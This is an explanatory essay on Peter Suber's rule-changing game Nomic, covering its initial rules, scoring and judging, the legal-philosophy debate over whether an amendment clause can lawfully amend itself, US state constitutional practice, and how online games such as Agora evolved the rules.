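# Peter Suber's Nomic and the Paradox of Self-Amendment

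## How Nomic works

Nomic is a game in which the players change the rules as they play. Peter Suber, a philosopher who taught at Earlham College, invented it in 1982 and named it after the Greek *nómos*, law. On each turn a player proposes a change to the rules, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. The players may change any rule, including the rules for voting, winning and changing rules. Groups have played it in person and online, and teachers have used it to train students in legal reasoning and drafting legislation.

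Suber built the game to illustrate an argument about law. Legal systems contain what the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called "rules of change", which govern how people may make, amend or repeal other rules, such as a constitution's amendment clause. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber (1990) argued that such a clause can authorize its own amendment, and that lawyers treat this as unremarkable even though it involves a logical contradiction. A Nomic player can try to use the game's amendment rules to amend those same rules on the first turn.

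Nomic appeared eight years before Suber's book. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published it in June 1982 in *Metamagical Themas*, his *Scientific American* column, under the title "About Nomic: a heroic game that explores the reflexivity of the law". (Reflexivity here means the law's application to itself.) Most of the content was Suber's. According to Ryan (1999), in *The Nomic Frequently Asked Questions List*, the column contained an early version of the rules, taken from the unpublished book, and Suber's commentary on the game's purpose and where it might go. Hofstadter added some reflections. In 1985 he reprinted the column in his book *Metamagical Themas*, with further discussion and feedback from readers, and renamed it "A Self-Modifying Game Based on Reflexivity in Law". He placed it directly after two chapters on self-referential sentences and one on self-replicating structures,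 which presented Suber's model of constitutional law as another example of self-reference.

Suber revised the rules for the 1990 book's Appendix 3, *Nomic*, which also has his fullest commentary. A few of the revisions change the course of a game.

### Constitution and statute

The US Congress makes statutes, and some of those statutes govern Congress. It can rewrite its parliamentary rules or committee structure by ordinary vote, but it cannot lower the supermajority needed to override a president's veto or abolish one of its own houses that way, because the Constitution fixes those things. Suber notes that the Constitution both prevails over conflicting statutes and is harder to amend. He argues that neither feature is much use without the other. If a simple majority could pass a statute that overrode the Constitution, the supermajority required for a constitutional amendment would protect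 nothing. He calls the combination "self-paternalism", a way for a people to protect itself against its own weak moments.

A game of Nomic begins with 29 rules, the Initial Set, which model a legal system in miniature. Rules 101 to 116 start out "immutable" and correspond to a constitution; Rules 201 to 213 start out mutable and correspond to statutes. Players can change the "immutable" rules too, but with more difficulty. Constitutions usually get this extra protection by requiring a more demanding vote on an amendment, while Suber chose a two-step procedure. Players must first turn an immutable rule into a mutable one, a step called transmutation, and may then amend or repeal it like any other mutable rule. Suber considered schemes with many more tiers, each with its own required majority, but settled on two to keep the game easy to learn, and players can vote to add a third.

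Rule 103 lists everything that counts as a rule-change. Players may enact, repeal or amend a mutable rule or an amendment of a mutable rule, and they may transmute a rule from immutable to mutable or the reverse. They may not amend an immutable rule directly. Under Rule 109, making an immutable rule mutable takes a unanimous vote, and the proposal must state the transmutation explicitly. Otherwise, a majority could pass a mutable rule that contradicted an immutable one and then claim to have transmuted the immutable rule by implication. Under Rule 110, if a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails and the mutable one is "entirely void".

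Rule 109 requires unanimity only for making an immutable rule mutable. Making a mutable rule immutable is an ordinary rule-change, which a bare majority can adopt once the game has switched to majority voting. Three players out of five could pass a rule that suits them and make it immutable on a later turn with the same three votes. The rule could then be removed only if all five players agreed.

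Rule 211 settles conflicts within a tier. The rule with the lower number prevails, unless one of the rules expressly defers to the other or claims precedence over it. If both make such claims, the lower number again prevails. Under Rule 108, proposals are numbered from 301 upward, and an amended rule takes the number of the proposal that amended it, so every amendment lowers a rule's rank. If the players reword Rule 202 and it becomes Rule 305, for example, it loses to every mutable rule numbered below 305 unless the new wording claims precedence.

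### Proposals, votes and permissions

Under Rule 202, a player on her turn proposes a rule change, which the players vote on, and then throws a die and adds the result to her score. Rule 104 guarantees a vote on every properly made proposal, and Rule 105 requires every player to vote. Proposals must be in writing. The other players may argue against a proposal or suggest improvements, but its author decides on the final wording. A successful change takes effect as soon as the vote ends and cannot apply retroactively.

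Rule 203 at first requires a unanimous vote to pass a proposal. In the 1990 text, the requirement drops to a simple majority after the second complete circuit of turns, unless players have amended the rule by then. The rules in *Nomic* (Suber, 1982) had no such clause, so one player could keep unanimity, and with it her own veto, for as long as the game lasted. Under the 1990 rule, preventing the change requires amending Rule 203, which itself takes a unanimous vote, so one player who wants majority rule can get it by voting against any such amendment and waiting.

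This conflicts somewhat with Suber's reason for starting with unanimity, which was to make the opening rules work as a social contract in which a majority could not override anyone who had not first agreed to run that risk. The 1982 game works exactly this way. In the 1990 game, the only consent a player ever needs to give is her agreement to play by the Initial Set, including the lapse. Suber might well consider that enough, since he presumes that everyone has to agree before a game can start, and he invites players who dislike his rules to rewrite them beforehand. He remarks that they would then be playing "constitutional convention" more than "legislation".

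Two of the immutable rules matter most philosophically. One is Rule 115, under which no rule-change is illegal merely because it applies to itself: "Even rule-changes that amend or repeal their own authority are permissible." A player may therefore use Rule 203 to amend Rule 203. Suber's book is mainly about whether logic also permits such changes.

Under Rule 116, players may do anything that no rule prohibits or regulates, except change the rules, which requires a rule's explicit or implied permission. If players repealed every rule that allowed amendment, they would therefore lose the power to amend. Rule 114 guards against this by requiring that there always be at least one mutable rule and that some rule-change always remain possible, although Rule 114 can itself be transmuted like any other rule. The 1982 version of Rule 116 allowed anything not "explicitly" prohibited. Suber dropped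 the adverb in 1990, which gives a player more room to argue that a rule forbids something by implication.

### Judgment, and two ways to win

Players who write rules in a hurry will write some bad ones and then disagree about them. Rule 212 provides a procedure called Judgment, which any player can invoke by insisting that there is a disagreement. The player who comes just before the one moving becomes the Judge and decides the question, even if it is about her own legitimacy as Judge. The others can overrule her only by a unanimous vote, and only before the next turn begins. If they do, the player before her in the order becomes the Judge of that question.

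Judges need not follow earlier Judges' decisions. Suber left out a doctrine of precedent because it would have required too much record-keeping, though he expected that players might vote one in, or gradually develop one as Judges felt pressed to treat like cases alike. Where the rules are silent, inconsistent or unclear, the 1990 text tells the Judge to consider first "game-custom and the spirit of the game". The 1982 text, as given both by Suber and in a later transcript compiled by Lee, Dominus and McCaughan (1992), allowed only "common morality, common logic, and the spirit of the game". The revision therefore removed morality and logic and added custom. In the book where the new wording appeared, Suber holds that social practice makes law valid and that neither logic nor morality can invalidate it. The revision fits that view closely, whether or not he had it in mind.

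The ordinary way to win is by points. Under Rule 208, the first player to reach 100 wins, or 200 in games by mail or computer. A player who scores only by throwing the die averages 3.5 points a turn and needs about 29 turns to reach 100. Suber made this part of the game dull on purpose so that players would replace it with something they liked better. He calls a game played for points "substantive". In a "procedural" game, players care little for points and try to make the rules paradoxical or unworkable, because Rule 213 offers another way to win. "The first player unable to complete a turn" wins if the rules make further play impossible, if nobody can settle finally whether a move is legal, or if the Judge, after her best reasoning, finds the arguments for and against a move's legality equally strong. Rule 213 takes precedence over every other rule about who wins. Suber points out that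 a wily player can therefore win by writing a paradox into an innocent-looking rule and getting it passed.

Suppose a player tries to win by making play impossible, and persuades the others to adopt this crude rule: "No turn is complete until the player moving has thrown a seven with one die. This rule takes precedence over Rule 202." The vote comes before the throw and the change takes effect at once, so the author of the new rule is the first player bound by it. She cannot throw a seven, so she cannot finish her turn, and she claims victory. Her opponents would invoke Judgment. They could argue that a rule that freezes play also makes all further rule-changes impossible, so it conflicts with Rule 114 and is void under Rule 110. She could answer that Rule 213 plainly provides for play becoming impossible, and that the immutable Rule 112 allows rules that name a winner when it does. The Judge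 could reasonably rule either way. A ruling for the author would stand if she supported it, because overruling the Judge requires the vote of every other player, including hers.

Rule 113 protects players by letting them forfeit at any time and barring any penalty that the penalized player considers worse than losing. Suber thought this necessary because players can vote to extend the game over anything, including the hours when they believe they have stopped playing. He notes that law does the same, since nobody can escape a murder charge by opting out of criminal law.

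### Five players by mail

In games by mail or computer, a player subtracts 291 from her proposal's number and multiplies the result by the fraction of votes in favor, rounding to the nearest whole number, instead of throwing a die. The 1982 rules had no separate scoring for such games. In an example game, five players, Adams, Baker, Cole, Dunn and Ellis, move in alphabetical order.

Adams opens with Proposal 301. Four players vote for it and Dunn votes against, so it fails for lack of unanimity. Adams still earns (301 − 291) × 4/5 = 8 points for the proposal's popularity, but Rule 206 takes 10 points from the author of a defeated proposal, so Adams ends with −2. Dunn gets nothing, because Rule 204 rewards only votes against proposals that win.

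Adams might dispute the arithmetic. The wording of Rule 202 is "the fraction of favorable votes it received, rounded to the nearest integer", and Adams could take this to mean rounding the fraction instead of the product. Four-fifths would become 1, the score would be 10, and Adams would break even. If Adams insists, Ellis becomes the Judge, as the player before Adams in the cycle. Ellis should rule against Adams, because under Rule 202 more popular proposals earn more points, and on Adams's reading three votes would earn as much as five. Only a unanimous vote of Adams, Baker, Cole and Dunn could reverse the ruling.

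After two circuits, the five players have made Proposals 301 to 310. If nobody has amended Rule 203, a proposal now needs only a simple majority to pass. Adams moves again with Proposal 311, which passes by three votes to two. The multiplier has risen to 20, so Adams earns 20 × 3/5 = 12 points, and Dunn and Ellis, who voted no, earn 10 each.

So a player can score nearly as many points by losing the vote as by winning it. Baker and Cole, whose votes passed Adams's proposal, get nothing. If a fourth player had supported it, that player could have gained 10 points by switching sides, and the proposal would still have passed. With one more defection it would have failed, leaving Adams with 8 − 10 = −2 again and the dissenters with nothing. Players who care only about points will want to oppose any proposal that will pass without their votes, which pushes every vote toward the narrowest margin.

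Another oddity of the scoring is that an author can gain points from a defeated proposal, because the multiplier grows with each proposal while the penalty for defeat stays at 10. As early as Proposal 305, an author who wins four votes out of five loses under unanimity but scores 14 × 4/5, or 11 after rounding, for a net gain of one point.

### Repealing the duty to obey

Rule 101 begins, "All players must always abide by all the rules then in effect". This rule is unwritten in most games. Suber wrote it down, along with other conditions players normally take for granted, such as everyone starting with zero points, so that players could change them.

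In the mail game the change would take at least two turns, since Rule 202 allows one proposal per turn. Baker, moving after Adams, offers Proposal 312, to transmute Rule 101 into a mutable rule. All five players must agree, even if Rule 203 has been amended. If they do, the old Rule 101 becomes Rule 312 and still binds everyone. In a conflict, however, it now yields to any immutable rule and, unless someone has written in a claim to precedence, to any mutable rule with a lower number. Then Cole offers Proposal 313, to repeal Rule 312, and three votes are enough to pass it. A player who agreed to the transmutation only to tidy up the wording has therefore given up her veto over repeal.

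After the game appeared in *Scientific American*, a German philosopher wrote to Suber insisting that Rule 101 be moved from the Initial Set into a truly immutable shell around the game. Suber replied in the 1990 commentary that the philosopher had missed an essential point. Rule 101 is in the Initial Set precisely so that players can amend it, and if they amend or repeal it, "they deserve what they get".

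The philosopher did have a point. A written duty to obey the rules cannot be what makes the rules binding, because anyone who doubts that she must follow rules will doubt that one too. Their force has to come from something outside the text, most plausibly the players' agreement to play. But this is as much a problem for his remedy as for Suber's rule. Moving Rule 101 into a shell would only produce another sentence that players could all agree to ignore. It is also unclear how much repealing Rule 101 would change in practice. Rule 201 would still require players to take turns, and players who wished to continue would presumably take them.

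At least one group did play with a shell, though only to handle administration. For games over the internet, Mark-Jason Dominus and fellow players added thirteen "typeless" rules, which Lee and colleagues reproduce. Nobody could amend, transmute or overrule them. The duty to obey stayed in the ordinary rules, while the typeless rules provided for a Moderator who collected the votes, rolled the dice and, under Rule 011, served as the Judge. Dominus later wanted to replace Rule 011 with a power to remove players who took too long over their moves, a change the players could not have made by vote.

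## Whether a rule can lawfully change itself

Rule 115 of Nomic lets players use Rule 203 to amend Rule 203. Constitutions usually don't specify whether people can use an amendment clause to amend itself. Suber argued in *The Dilemma*, a chapter of his book, that both possibilities cause problems. In a legal system with a hierarchy of rules, the constitution's amendment clause is normally the highest rule of change, so people can use it to change any other rule but can't use any other rule to change it. If the clause does not apply to itself, nobody can lawfully change it. Adding a higher rule would only move the problem up a level, since that rule would either be unchangeable or need another above it. If the clause does apply to itself, it may authorize a replacement that contradicts it.

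### Ross's argument

The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross made the fullest case against self-amendment in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law" (*Mind*, 1969). He treated an amendment as a deduction. The premises are the existing rule of change and the fact that people followed its procedure, and the conclusion is the new rule. On this view, which Suber calls the inference model of law, a change is legally valid only if the matching deduction is logically valid.

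Suppose that five Nomic players vote unanimously, on the first turn, to replace unanimity with majority rule. Ross's deduction would run:

- Premise: a rule-change passes if and only if the vote for it is unanimous.
- Fact: the vote for this rule-change was unanimous.
- Conclusion: a rule-change passes if and only if a majority votes for it.

A later proposal supported by three of the five players would fail under the premise but pass under the conclusion. A deduction is invalid if its premises are consistent with each other and its conclusion contradicts one of them, so on the inference model the players have changed nothing. In *Self-Application*, Suber attributes the contradiction to each rule making its condition the only way to pass a proposal. If Rule 203 had made unanimity sufficient but not necessary, a new rule making a majority sufficient would have been compatible with it.

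The deduction shows only that the new rule is valid. The contradiction also depends on an unstated step, in which one treats both rules as true statements about how changes pass without specifying when each applies.

Ross's argument applies to any substantial change to a rule of change, even a reversible one. Nomic players who drop the unanimity requirement, for example, could later vote it back in. A change meant to be irrevocable raises a further problem, which Suber treats as a version of the paradox of omnipotence. In that paradox, an all-powerful god either can or cannot make a stone too heavy for her to lift. If she can, there is a stone she cannot lift, and if she cannot, there is a stone she cannot make. Likewise, if lawmakers can use an amendment clause to limit that clause forever, they can enact a rule they cannot repeal. If they cannot, there is already a rule they cannot enact.

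Some paradoxes prove that a thing does not exist. A barber who shaves all and only the men in town who do not shave themselves would have to shave himself if and only if he did not, so no such barber exists. The Liar paradox, "This very statement is false", cannot be solved so easily, because the sentence plainly does exist. Philosophers generally class omnipotence with the Barber and conclude that no being can do every act at every time. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) argues that if the same is true of law, and no legal power is omnipotent, then some rule must be beyond lawful change and should be findable in legal history. He doubts that anyone can find one. He therefore puts self-amendment nearer to the Liar and asks how law functions despite the contradiction.

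### Attempts to remove the contradiction

The usual first response is that the old and new rules are never in force together. Hart gave this response in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964), replying to a shorter version of Ross's argument from 1958. He said that people use the original procedure until the new one replaces it, and the new one from then on. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, thinks Ross had an adequate answer. Ross distinguished a legal contradiction, between inconsistent laws in force at the same time, from a logical contradiction, between inconsistent propositions regardless of date. Separating the rules in time removes only the legal contradiction. Ross added that a later law displaces an earlier one because the two conflict.

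Ross also argued that a rule cannot survive the loss of its authority. In a deduction, a conclusion loses its support if someone withdraws a premise. Similarly, if majority rule takes effect at the moment the old Rule 203 lapses, it rests on a premise that nobody asserts any longer. The legal philosopher John Finnis later called a rule's supposed survival after its authority has gone "transtemporal validation".

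Ross also objected that a sentence about itself is meaningless, because a reader who tries to establish what it refers to never gets to the end. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, replied in 1972 that self-amendment does not require self-reference. The unanimity requirement in Rule 203, for example, does not mention itself, but it governs rule-changes in general, including changes to Rule 203. Hart had already pointed out that a clause which mentions itself along with other rules has a definite content, and Ross narrowed his objection in response. Suber adds that if self-reference made an amendment clause meaningless, nobody could use the clause for ordinary amendments either. His argument seems decisive against the charge of meaninglessness, but it does not resolve the conflict between unanimity and majority rule.

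Another response to the paradox distinguishes kinds of omnipotence. In "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955), the philosopher J. L. Mackie separated unlimited power to make laws about conduct from unlimited power to make laws about lawmaking. A parliament with unlimited power over lawmaking could restrict its successors, so later parliaments would not be guaranteed full power over conduct. Hart similarly distinguished continuing power, which includes everything except the ability to irrevocably limit itself, from self-embracing power, which includes that ability too. British lawyers have long disputed whether Parliament, which includes the House of Lords, could irrevocably abolish the Lords. Hart's distinction gives an answer without paradox in either case, since Parliament could do so if its power is self-embracing but not if it is continuing.

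In a second chapter, *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber replies that Ross's contradiction arises with both continuing and self-embracing power. Lawmakers with continuing power might add a popular referendum as a new method of amendment, which would permit something the old clause forbade without limiting their power. Self-embracing power authorizes a contradictory replacement, and Suber calls it the "authorization fallacy" to suppose that authorizing a contradiction removes it. He is right about Ross's argument, but the distinction between the two powers still achieves Mackie and Hart's main aim of turning the puzzle about omnipotence into an ordinary question about which power a legislature has.

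If a constitution has two methods of amendment, people might also avoid self-amendment by using the first to amend the second and then the second to amend the first. In *Conclusions and Explorations*, Suber calls this the see-saw method. He is unsure that it can reach every result, and he notes that most amendment clauses did not change this way. Nomic players would have trouble starting, because Rule 203 is exclusive and a second method would contradict it.

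Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. The new clause then contradicts the old one but not the rule that authorizes it. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that the only reason to believe in such a rule is that it would solve Ross's problem. The rule is also immutable, since nothing is above it. The constitutional scholar Geoffrey Marshall observed that anyone who doubts that a new clause can become valid should wonder how the present one did. Ross's rule cannot supply the first clause, because it only passes authority from one clause to the next.

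Nomic's Rule 101 is a written rule close to Ross's. It binds players to the rules "in the form in which they are then in effect", so when they amend Rule 203, their obedience transfers to the new version. But Suber let players repeal Rule 101.

### Acceptance in place of inference

Suber concludes that Ross was right about the logic, as far as it had developed, but wrong about law. If every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws. No law has one, so no law would be valid. A revolutionary government could never become lawful, and neither could any government descended from it. Ross could stop the regress by allowing one rule to authorize itself, or to rest on something other than a rule, but he would then give up the principle he used against self-amendment.

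The alternative comes from Hart, who held that a legal system's ultimate test of what counts as law, its "rule of recognition", rests on how officials behave and not on a further rule. He noticed that courts sometimes settle questions about their own powers without prior authority, and acquire the authority afterwards because everyone goes along with the decision. "Here all that succeeds is success", he wrote. Suber extends this into his direct acceptance theory, on which the practice of a people and its officials can make any rule valid, whether or not a higher rule authorizes it. So a new amendment clause can contradict the old one and still be law. People can accept a law in this sense without approving of it, and even if they have barely heard of it.

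In his preface, Suber expects followers of Ross to complain that he begs the question by looking to legal practice for the answer. He replies that they beg it too, by assuming that logic governs law. He also admits, in *Conclusions and Explorations*, that his solution is in one sense "a logical cheat", because someone who decides to live with a contradiction has given up on solving the paradox. Accepting a contradiction would also seem to let every possible law into the legal system, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suber answers that courts do not treat everything deducible from valid law as law. He expects people to tolerate a harmless contradiction in the concept of a useful procedure, but to resist one that requires the same person to do incompatible things.

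The theory also implies that no rule is absolutely immutable. A self-entrenched rule binds a later generation only if that generation accepts that it is bound. Alabama's 1901 constitution based representation in the legislature on population and provided that this "shall not be changed by constitutional amendment", the most explicit language of its kind that Suber found in any American constitution. In 1955 the state's justices held that an amendment could remove the prohibition itself. Such a rule might still last forever if nobody gathers enough support to change it, so Suber calls its immutability "contingent". He takes the same view of any limit that lawmakers place on the amending power, because no wording can guarantee that it will be permanent.

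### Self-amendment in 47 states

*Self-Amendment of State Amendment Clauses*, an appendix to Suber's book, surveys all 50 US states as of January 1, 1981. Suber found that 35 had used their current amendment clause to amend that same clause. Another 12 had not, but had replaced an earlier constitution, including its amendment clause. Suber presumed they did so under the old clause's authority and counted this as indirect self-amendment. That makes 47 states, all but Arizona, Wisconsin and Wyoming. The federal clause, Article V, has never been formally amended.

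According to the appendix, five of the 12 (Florida, Illinois, Michigan, Missouri and Montana) also directly amended an earlier clause, bringing the total for direct self-amendment to 40. The other seven depend on Suber's presumption, and he acknowledges that state codes often don't record the authority under which a new constitution was made. He elsewhere calls the history of all 47 "unambiguous", which is too strong for those seven.

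In a clear case of self-amendment, Kansas repealed and replaced its whole amendment clause on November 3, 1970. The following year, in *Moore v. Shanahan*, a court held the change valid because the state had properly submitted it under the old clause. This is the derivation that Ross thought impossible. Suber also claims that no court has struck down a self-amendment "for any reason", but his own appendix includes a counterexample. In 1887 a Nevada court invalidated changes to that state's amendment clause because the legislature had not entered them properly in its journals. The error does little to weaken his argument, since the court objected to the record-keeping and not to the logic of self-amendment.

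The survey refutes the claim that amendment clauses never change by their own procedures. It is weaker evidence against Ross, who proposed his unwritten rule to explain exactly such changes and could have predicted the changes in the same 47 states. The way lawyers explained the changes favors Suber. The Kansas court relied on the old clause and did not need a rule above the constitution.

### What acceptance explains

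Suber gives two accounts of a case like Kansas. In the first, the old clause authorized the new one, and people accepted the result despite the contradiction. In the second, the new clause got its authority directly from people's acceptance, so there was no self-amendment. He prefers the first account, in which self-amendment did occur, but says there is no need to choose.

I think there is more need than he allows, because acceptance could make the old clause redundant. Louisiana's 1898 constitution did not provide for revision by convention, but the legislature called for a revision anyway, and the state adopted a new constitution in 1913. If acceptance could make that document law without any clause, it is unclear what the old clause contributed in Kansas. The best answer is that it affected what people were willing to accept. As Suber notes, they are much less likely to accept a new amendment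 clause if its makers ignored the old one's procedure.

This answer gives the old clause a real role, but it also brings Suber closer to Ross. A people that follows each amendment clause until it produces a successor, and then follows the successor, acts in accordance with Ross's unwritten rule. Suber's version is better because it replaces Ross's immutable rule with a custom, which can begin without prior authority and which people can abandon. But these advantages do not depend on a contradiction in the law.

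A different difficulty is that courts in several countries have struck down constitutional amendments for altering a constitution's "basic structure", even where the text does not protect it (Dinan 2020). By the legal tests that Suber tells us to consult, some legal systems therefore do put certain changes beyond the amending power, although the US Supreme Court has never invalidated a federal amendment on any ground. Suber could reply that these limits last only as long as people accept them. That is true, but it makes his thesis very hard to refute, because repealing a supposedly immutable rule would show that it was mutable, while a rule that is never repealed could still be called only contingently immutable. The thesis is most plausible as the claim that no legal text can guarantee its own survival, which does not imply that anyone is legally entitled today to make a change that the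 courts forbid.

### Putting dates in the rules

A more basic objection is that there may be no contradiction to accept. Let *t* be the moment when the Nomic players finish voting for majority rule. The old rule covers votes up to *t*, and the new rule covers votes after it. A proposal with three supporters out of five would fail before *t* and pass after it, which is consistent. The 1990 version of Rule 203 already works this way, since it requires unanimity for the first two circuits and a simple majority after that.

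One can rebuild Ross's deduction along these lines:

- At any time, a rule-change passes if and only if it meets the voting requirement then in force.
- A requirement stays in force until the players replace it by a change that passes.
- Unanimity was in force up to *t*, when the players voted unanimously to replace it with majority rule.
- Therefore majority rule is in force after *t*, until the players replace it.

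The conclusion does not contradict any of the premises. Ross might say that the first two premises restate his unwritten rule, but they need not be a further law that anyone enacts or obeys. They can describe what it means for a procedure to be in force.

Suber saw this possibility and thought that a clause worded to be valid only until amended would "probably work as advertised" once logicians had developed a logic of obligation with time indices. Yet later in the same chapter he sided with Ross and held that the rules would be inconsistent even if they stated different periods of validity. That follows only if the test of inconsistency ignores dates, and whether it should is the point in dispute. In the notes to his 1990 essay, Suber wrote that he was "coming to suspect" that a logic with dates could succeed.

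He maintained that even this would not save the inference model, because the new rule would outlast the rule that authorized it. He is right about the model as he defines it, but ordinary rules routinely outlast the rules that authorized them. For example, a rule that Nomic players adopt unanimously in the first circuit stays in force after the unanimity requirement lapses. A model that forbids this is too strict for ordinary legislation, so its failure is weak evidence about self-amendment in particular.

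*Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), a later article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence*, also dissolves the paradox by adding time. It argues that self-reference in constitutions looks problematic because basic first-order logic cannot represent it, and that self-reference in legal change effectively stands for a time dimension. The article treats logic as insufficient because judges still have to translate a fundamental change into terms the legal system recognizes. It also notes that the logic of norms is unsettled, and that there is disagreement even about whether the principle of contradiction applies to norms.

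The contradiction therefore seems to come from leaving out the dates. This undercuts Suber's claim that American law tolerates a real contradiction every time a state amends its amendment clause. It doesn't affect his claim that law does not need logicians' approval, which he considered more important. He wrote that this claim would stand even if someone found a satisfactory logical solution.

### Two questions for players

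Players of *Nomic* are left to work out whether they can make a rule truly immutable while keeping some power to amend, and whether they can abolish the power to amend completely and irrevocably. Suber suggests that the inference model might fit games better than law, because a game's rules are few and explicit. But players choose to play, so their agreement is a more obvious source of authority than agreement is in law.

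To make a rule unamendable, players would need a clause that protects both the rule and itself. Suber gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended" in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. In Nomic, this clause would not be enough, because Rule 103 lets players transmute any immutable rule into a mutable one. Players would also have to transmute Rule 103, amend it to exempt R and the clause, and entrench the amended version so that later players could not undo the exemption. The rules would then provide no way to repeal R, although players could still amend most other rules.

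Nomic players might still get around R by leaving its wording intact and passing another rule that deprives it of effect, as happened in New Mexico. The state's constitution allowed legislators to propose amendments at "any regular session" and protected this provision from ordinary amendment. In 1940, an ordinary amendment to another article limited sessions in even-numbered years to a short list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. The attorney general concluded in 1965 that this had changed the protected provision.

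Abolishing the amendment power takes more work. Under Rule 116 every rule-change needs a rule's permission, so the direct method is to remove all the permissions. Rule 104 provides for votes on proposals and for their adoption, Rule 114 requires that some rule-change always remain possible, and Rules 202 to 206 presuppose amendment. A quicker method is to set a voting requirement that nobody can meet, for example by amending Rule 203 to require one more vote than there are players. Rule 114 would make this amendment void, so the players must first transmute Rule 114 by unanimous vote and then repeal it. They must do the same with Rule 109, which would otherwise still let them transmute immutable rules by a unanimous vote. They would be wise to deal with Rule 103 as well, in case a Judge reads it as a guarantee that every rule stays open to change. Rule 104 can stay, because every proposal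 it puts to a vote will fail.

The players can then use Rule 203 to amend Rule 203 for the last time. Play continues, but a game with dice can no longer end on points. Each player must still make a proposal on her turn, loses 10 points under Rule 206 when it fails, and gains at most six from the die, so her score falls by at least four points a turn. Rule 213 does not produce a winner either, since players can still complete their turns. If they had instead repealed Rules 202 to 206, leaving Rule 203 until last, no rule would specify what a turn consists of. The next player could then claim victory under Rule 213 as the first player unable to complete a turn.

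Whether the power would be gone for good depends on what the players do next. In *Nomic*, Suber allows that a Judge, if there still were one, might find an "inherent power" to amend. The players could also agree to restore the old Rule 203. Suber holds that a people who repeal their amendment clause are much less likely to accept its revival, but that they still could, and in 1990 he thought Colombia was on the verge of doing so. In the game, Rule 116 forbids such a revival. Suber considers Nomic the same game over time because existing rules produce every change, and he leaves players to decide whether their common practice can repair a break. If it cannot, players who bring back Rule 203 by general agreement have started a new game.

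## What happened when people played Nomic online

Online games of Nomic have lasted for years, with players joining, leaving and rewriting most of the rules. Steve Gardner, who helped start Nomic World in August 1992, called it the first of these games in *The concept of a 'rule change' in Suber's Initial Ruleset* (1997). Its opening game stalled because every rule change needed a unanimous vote. A player called Lindrum tried to end the deadlock with a constitutional coup, and the game broke up in the resulting crisis. The players began again that October with weaker judges, who could only declare statements true, false or undecided. Nomic World later collapsed, and Agora, an email game, replaced it on June 30, 1993.

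Nearly all the evidence about these games comes from the players, in the form of rulesets, rulings and essays, many of them in Agora's archive of players' theses. Some of these players took part in the disputes they describe, and nobody ran the games as experiments. Gardner also notes that two other games, Ackanomic and Thring, were roughly modelled on Agora, so a habit that all three share may have a single origin.

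### Agora's rules

Agora was still running in 2026. According to Agora Nomic's *Welcome to Agora!*, around 200 people have played over 33 years, with 15 to 20 playing at any one time. The game had 146 rules on December 26, 2025 (Agora Nomic, *The Short Logical Ruleset*, 2025), compared with 29 in Suber's Initial Set.

Agorans don't take turns or throw dice to score. Any player can submit a proposal by email, and voting normally lasts seven days. Players usually win through a subgame, such as a variant of Diplomacy or Go, and the main game then continues. An amended rule keeps its number, so rewording a rule doesn't lower its rank, as it would under Suber's Rule 108. Judges consult past judgments when the rules are unclear, a form of precedent that Suber left out.

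Agora also protects the power to amend more strictly than Suber's rules do. His Rule 114 requires only that some rule-change remain possible, which players can satisfy while making change hopeless in practice. In Nomic World, six players stood to gain points when bad proposals failed. They drafted one that would have required all future proposals to be in Basque, and another that would have extended the voting period from a week to 53 years. Agora's Rule 1698 cancels any change that would leave players without a reasonable way to make arbitrary rule changes within four weeks. Players determined to freeze the game could still repeal Rule 1698 first, as they could Rule 114.

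### From two tiers to a scale

Agora began with Suber's mutable and immutable rules. Caruso (1995), in *Agora Nomic*, listed the removal of immutable rules and the controversy it caused among the main themes of the preceding months. Each rule instead received a Mutability Index, a number that set how hard it was to change and how much precedence it had. According to Agora's published rule history, changing Rule 101 required unanimity until March 15, 1995, when a proposal gave it an index of 3.

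Agora's current rules use a similar number called power, which ranges from 0.1 to 4 for a rule. If two rules conflict, the one with more power prevails. If their power is equal, the outcome depends first on any provisions in the rules about their own precedence and then, as in Suber's game, on which rule has the lower number.

Power also determines how much support a change needs. Every proposal has an adoption index of at least 1, and it passes if the ratio of votes for to votes against is at least that index and greater than 1. It then takes effect with power equal to its index, up to 4. A proposal with power below 3 cannot amend a rule more powerful than itself or give any rule more power than the proposal has. With 16 voters of equal strength, amending a rule of power 1 takes a vote of 9 to 7, a rule of power 2 takes 11 to 5, and a rule of power 3 takes 12 to 4.

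In Suber's design, a bare majority can eventually make a rule immutable, but only a unanimous vote can undo that. Agora closes this gap for protection levels up to power 3 by requiring as large a majority to protect a rule as to amend it afterwards.

The scale works differently above 3, because Rule 2140, which contains these limits, applies only to instruments with power below 3. Under its wording, a proposal that passes by three to one can amend even Rule 101, which has power 4. The player ais523 (2013), in *Judge's Arguments and Evidence on CFJ 3381*, described power 3 as "effectively total power" except where rules contradict each other outright. The higher levels therefore matter mainly for deciding which rule wins a conflict. No single player can veto changes to the most basic rules, unlike in Suber's game, where any player can veto the transmutation of an immutable rule.

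### Can a rule change other rules?

Agora's Rule 2221 lets a player correct the spelling or grammar of any rule if nobody objects. Rule 2221 itself then amends the other rule, without a proposal or a vote. Gardner argued that under the Initial Set, a rule cannot create, amend or repeal another rule on its own, because such changes need an adopted proposal.

His evidence is the wording of the rules. Rule 103 defines a rule-change without specifying how one comes about, but later rules describe rule-changes as things that players propose, vote on and adopt. Under Rule 104, changes "proposed in the proper way" go to a vote and pass only with the required number of votes. Rule 107 prevents a change from taking effect before the end of "the vote that adopted it". Rule 108 gives "each rule change" a number in the same series as proposals, which would be strange if some changes happened automatically.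 Rules 202 to 206 also imply a proposal and a vote.

Gardner allowed one exception, for rules that amend or repeal themselves. He thought Rule 115 permitted them because it allows rule-changes that "amend or repeal their own authority". The 1990 version of Rule 203, which switches automatically to majority rule, is a good example, though Gardner quoted the older version.

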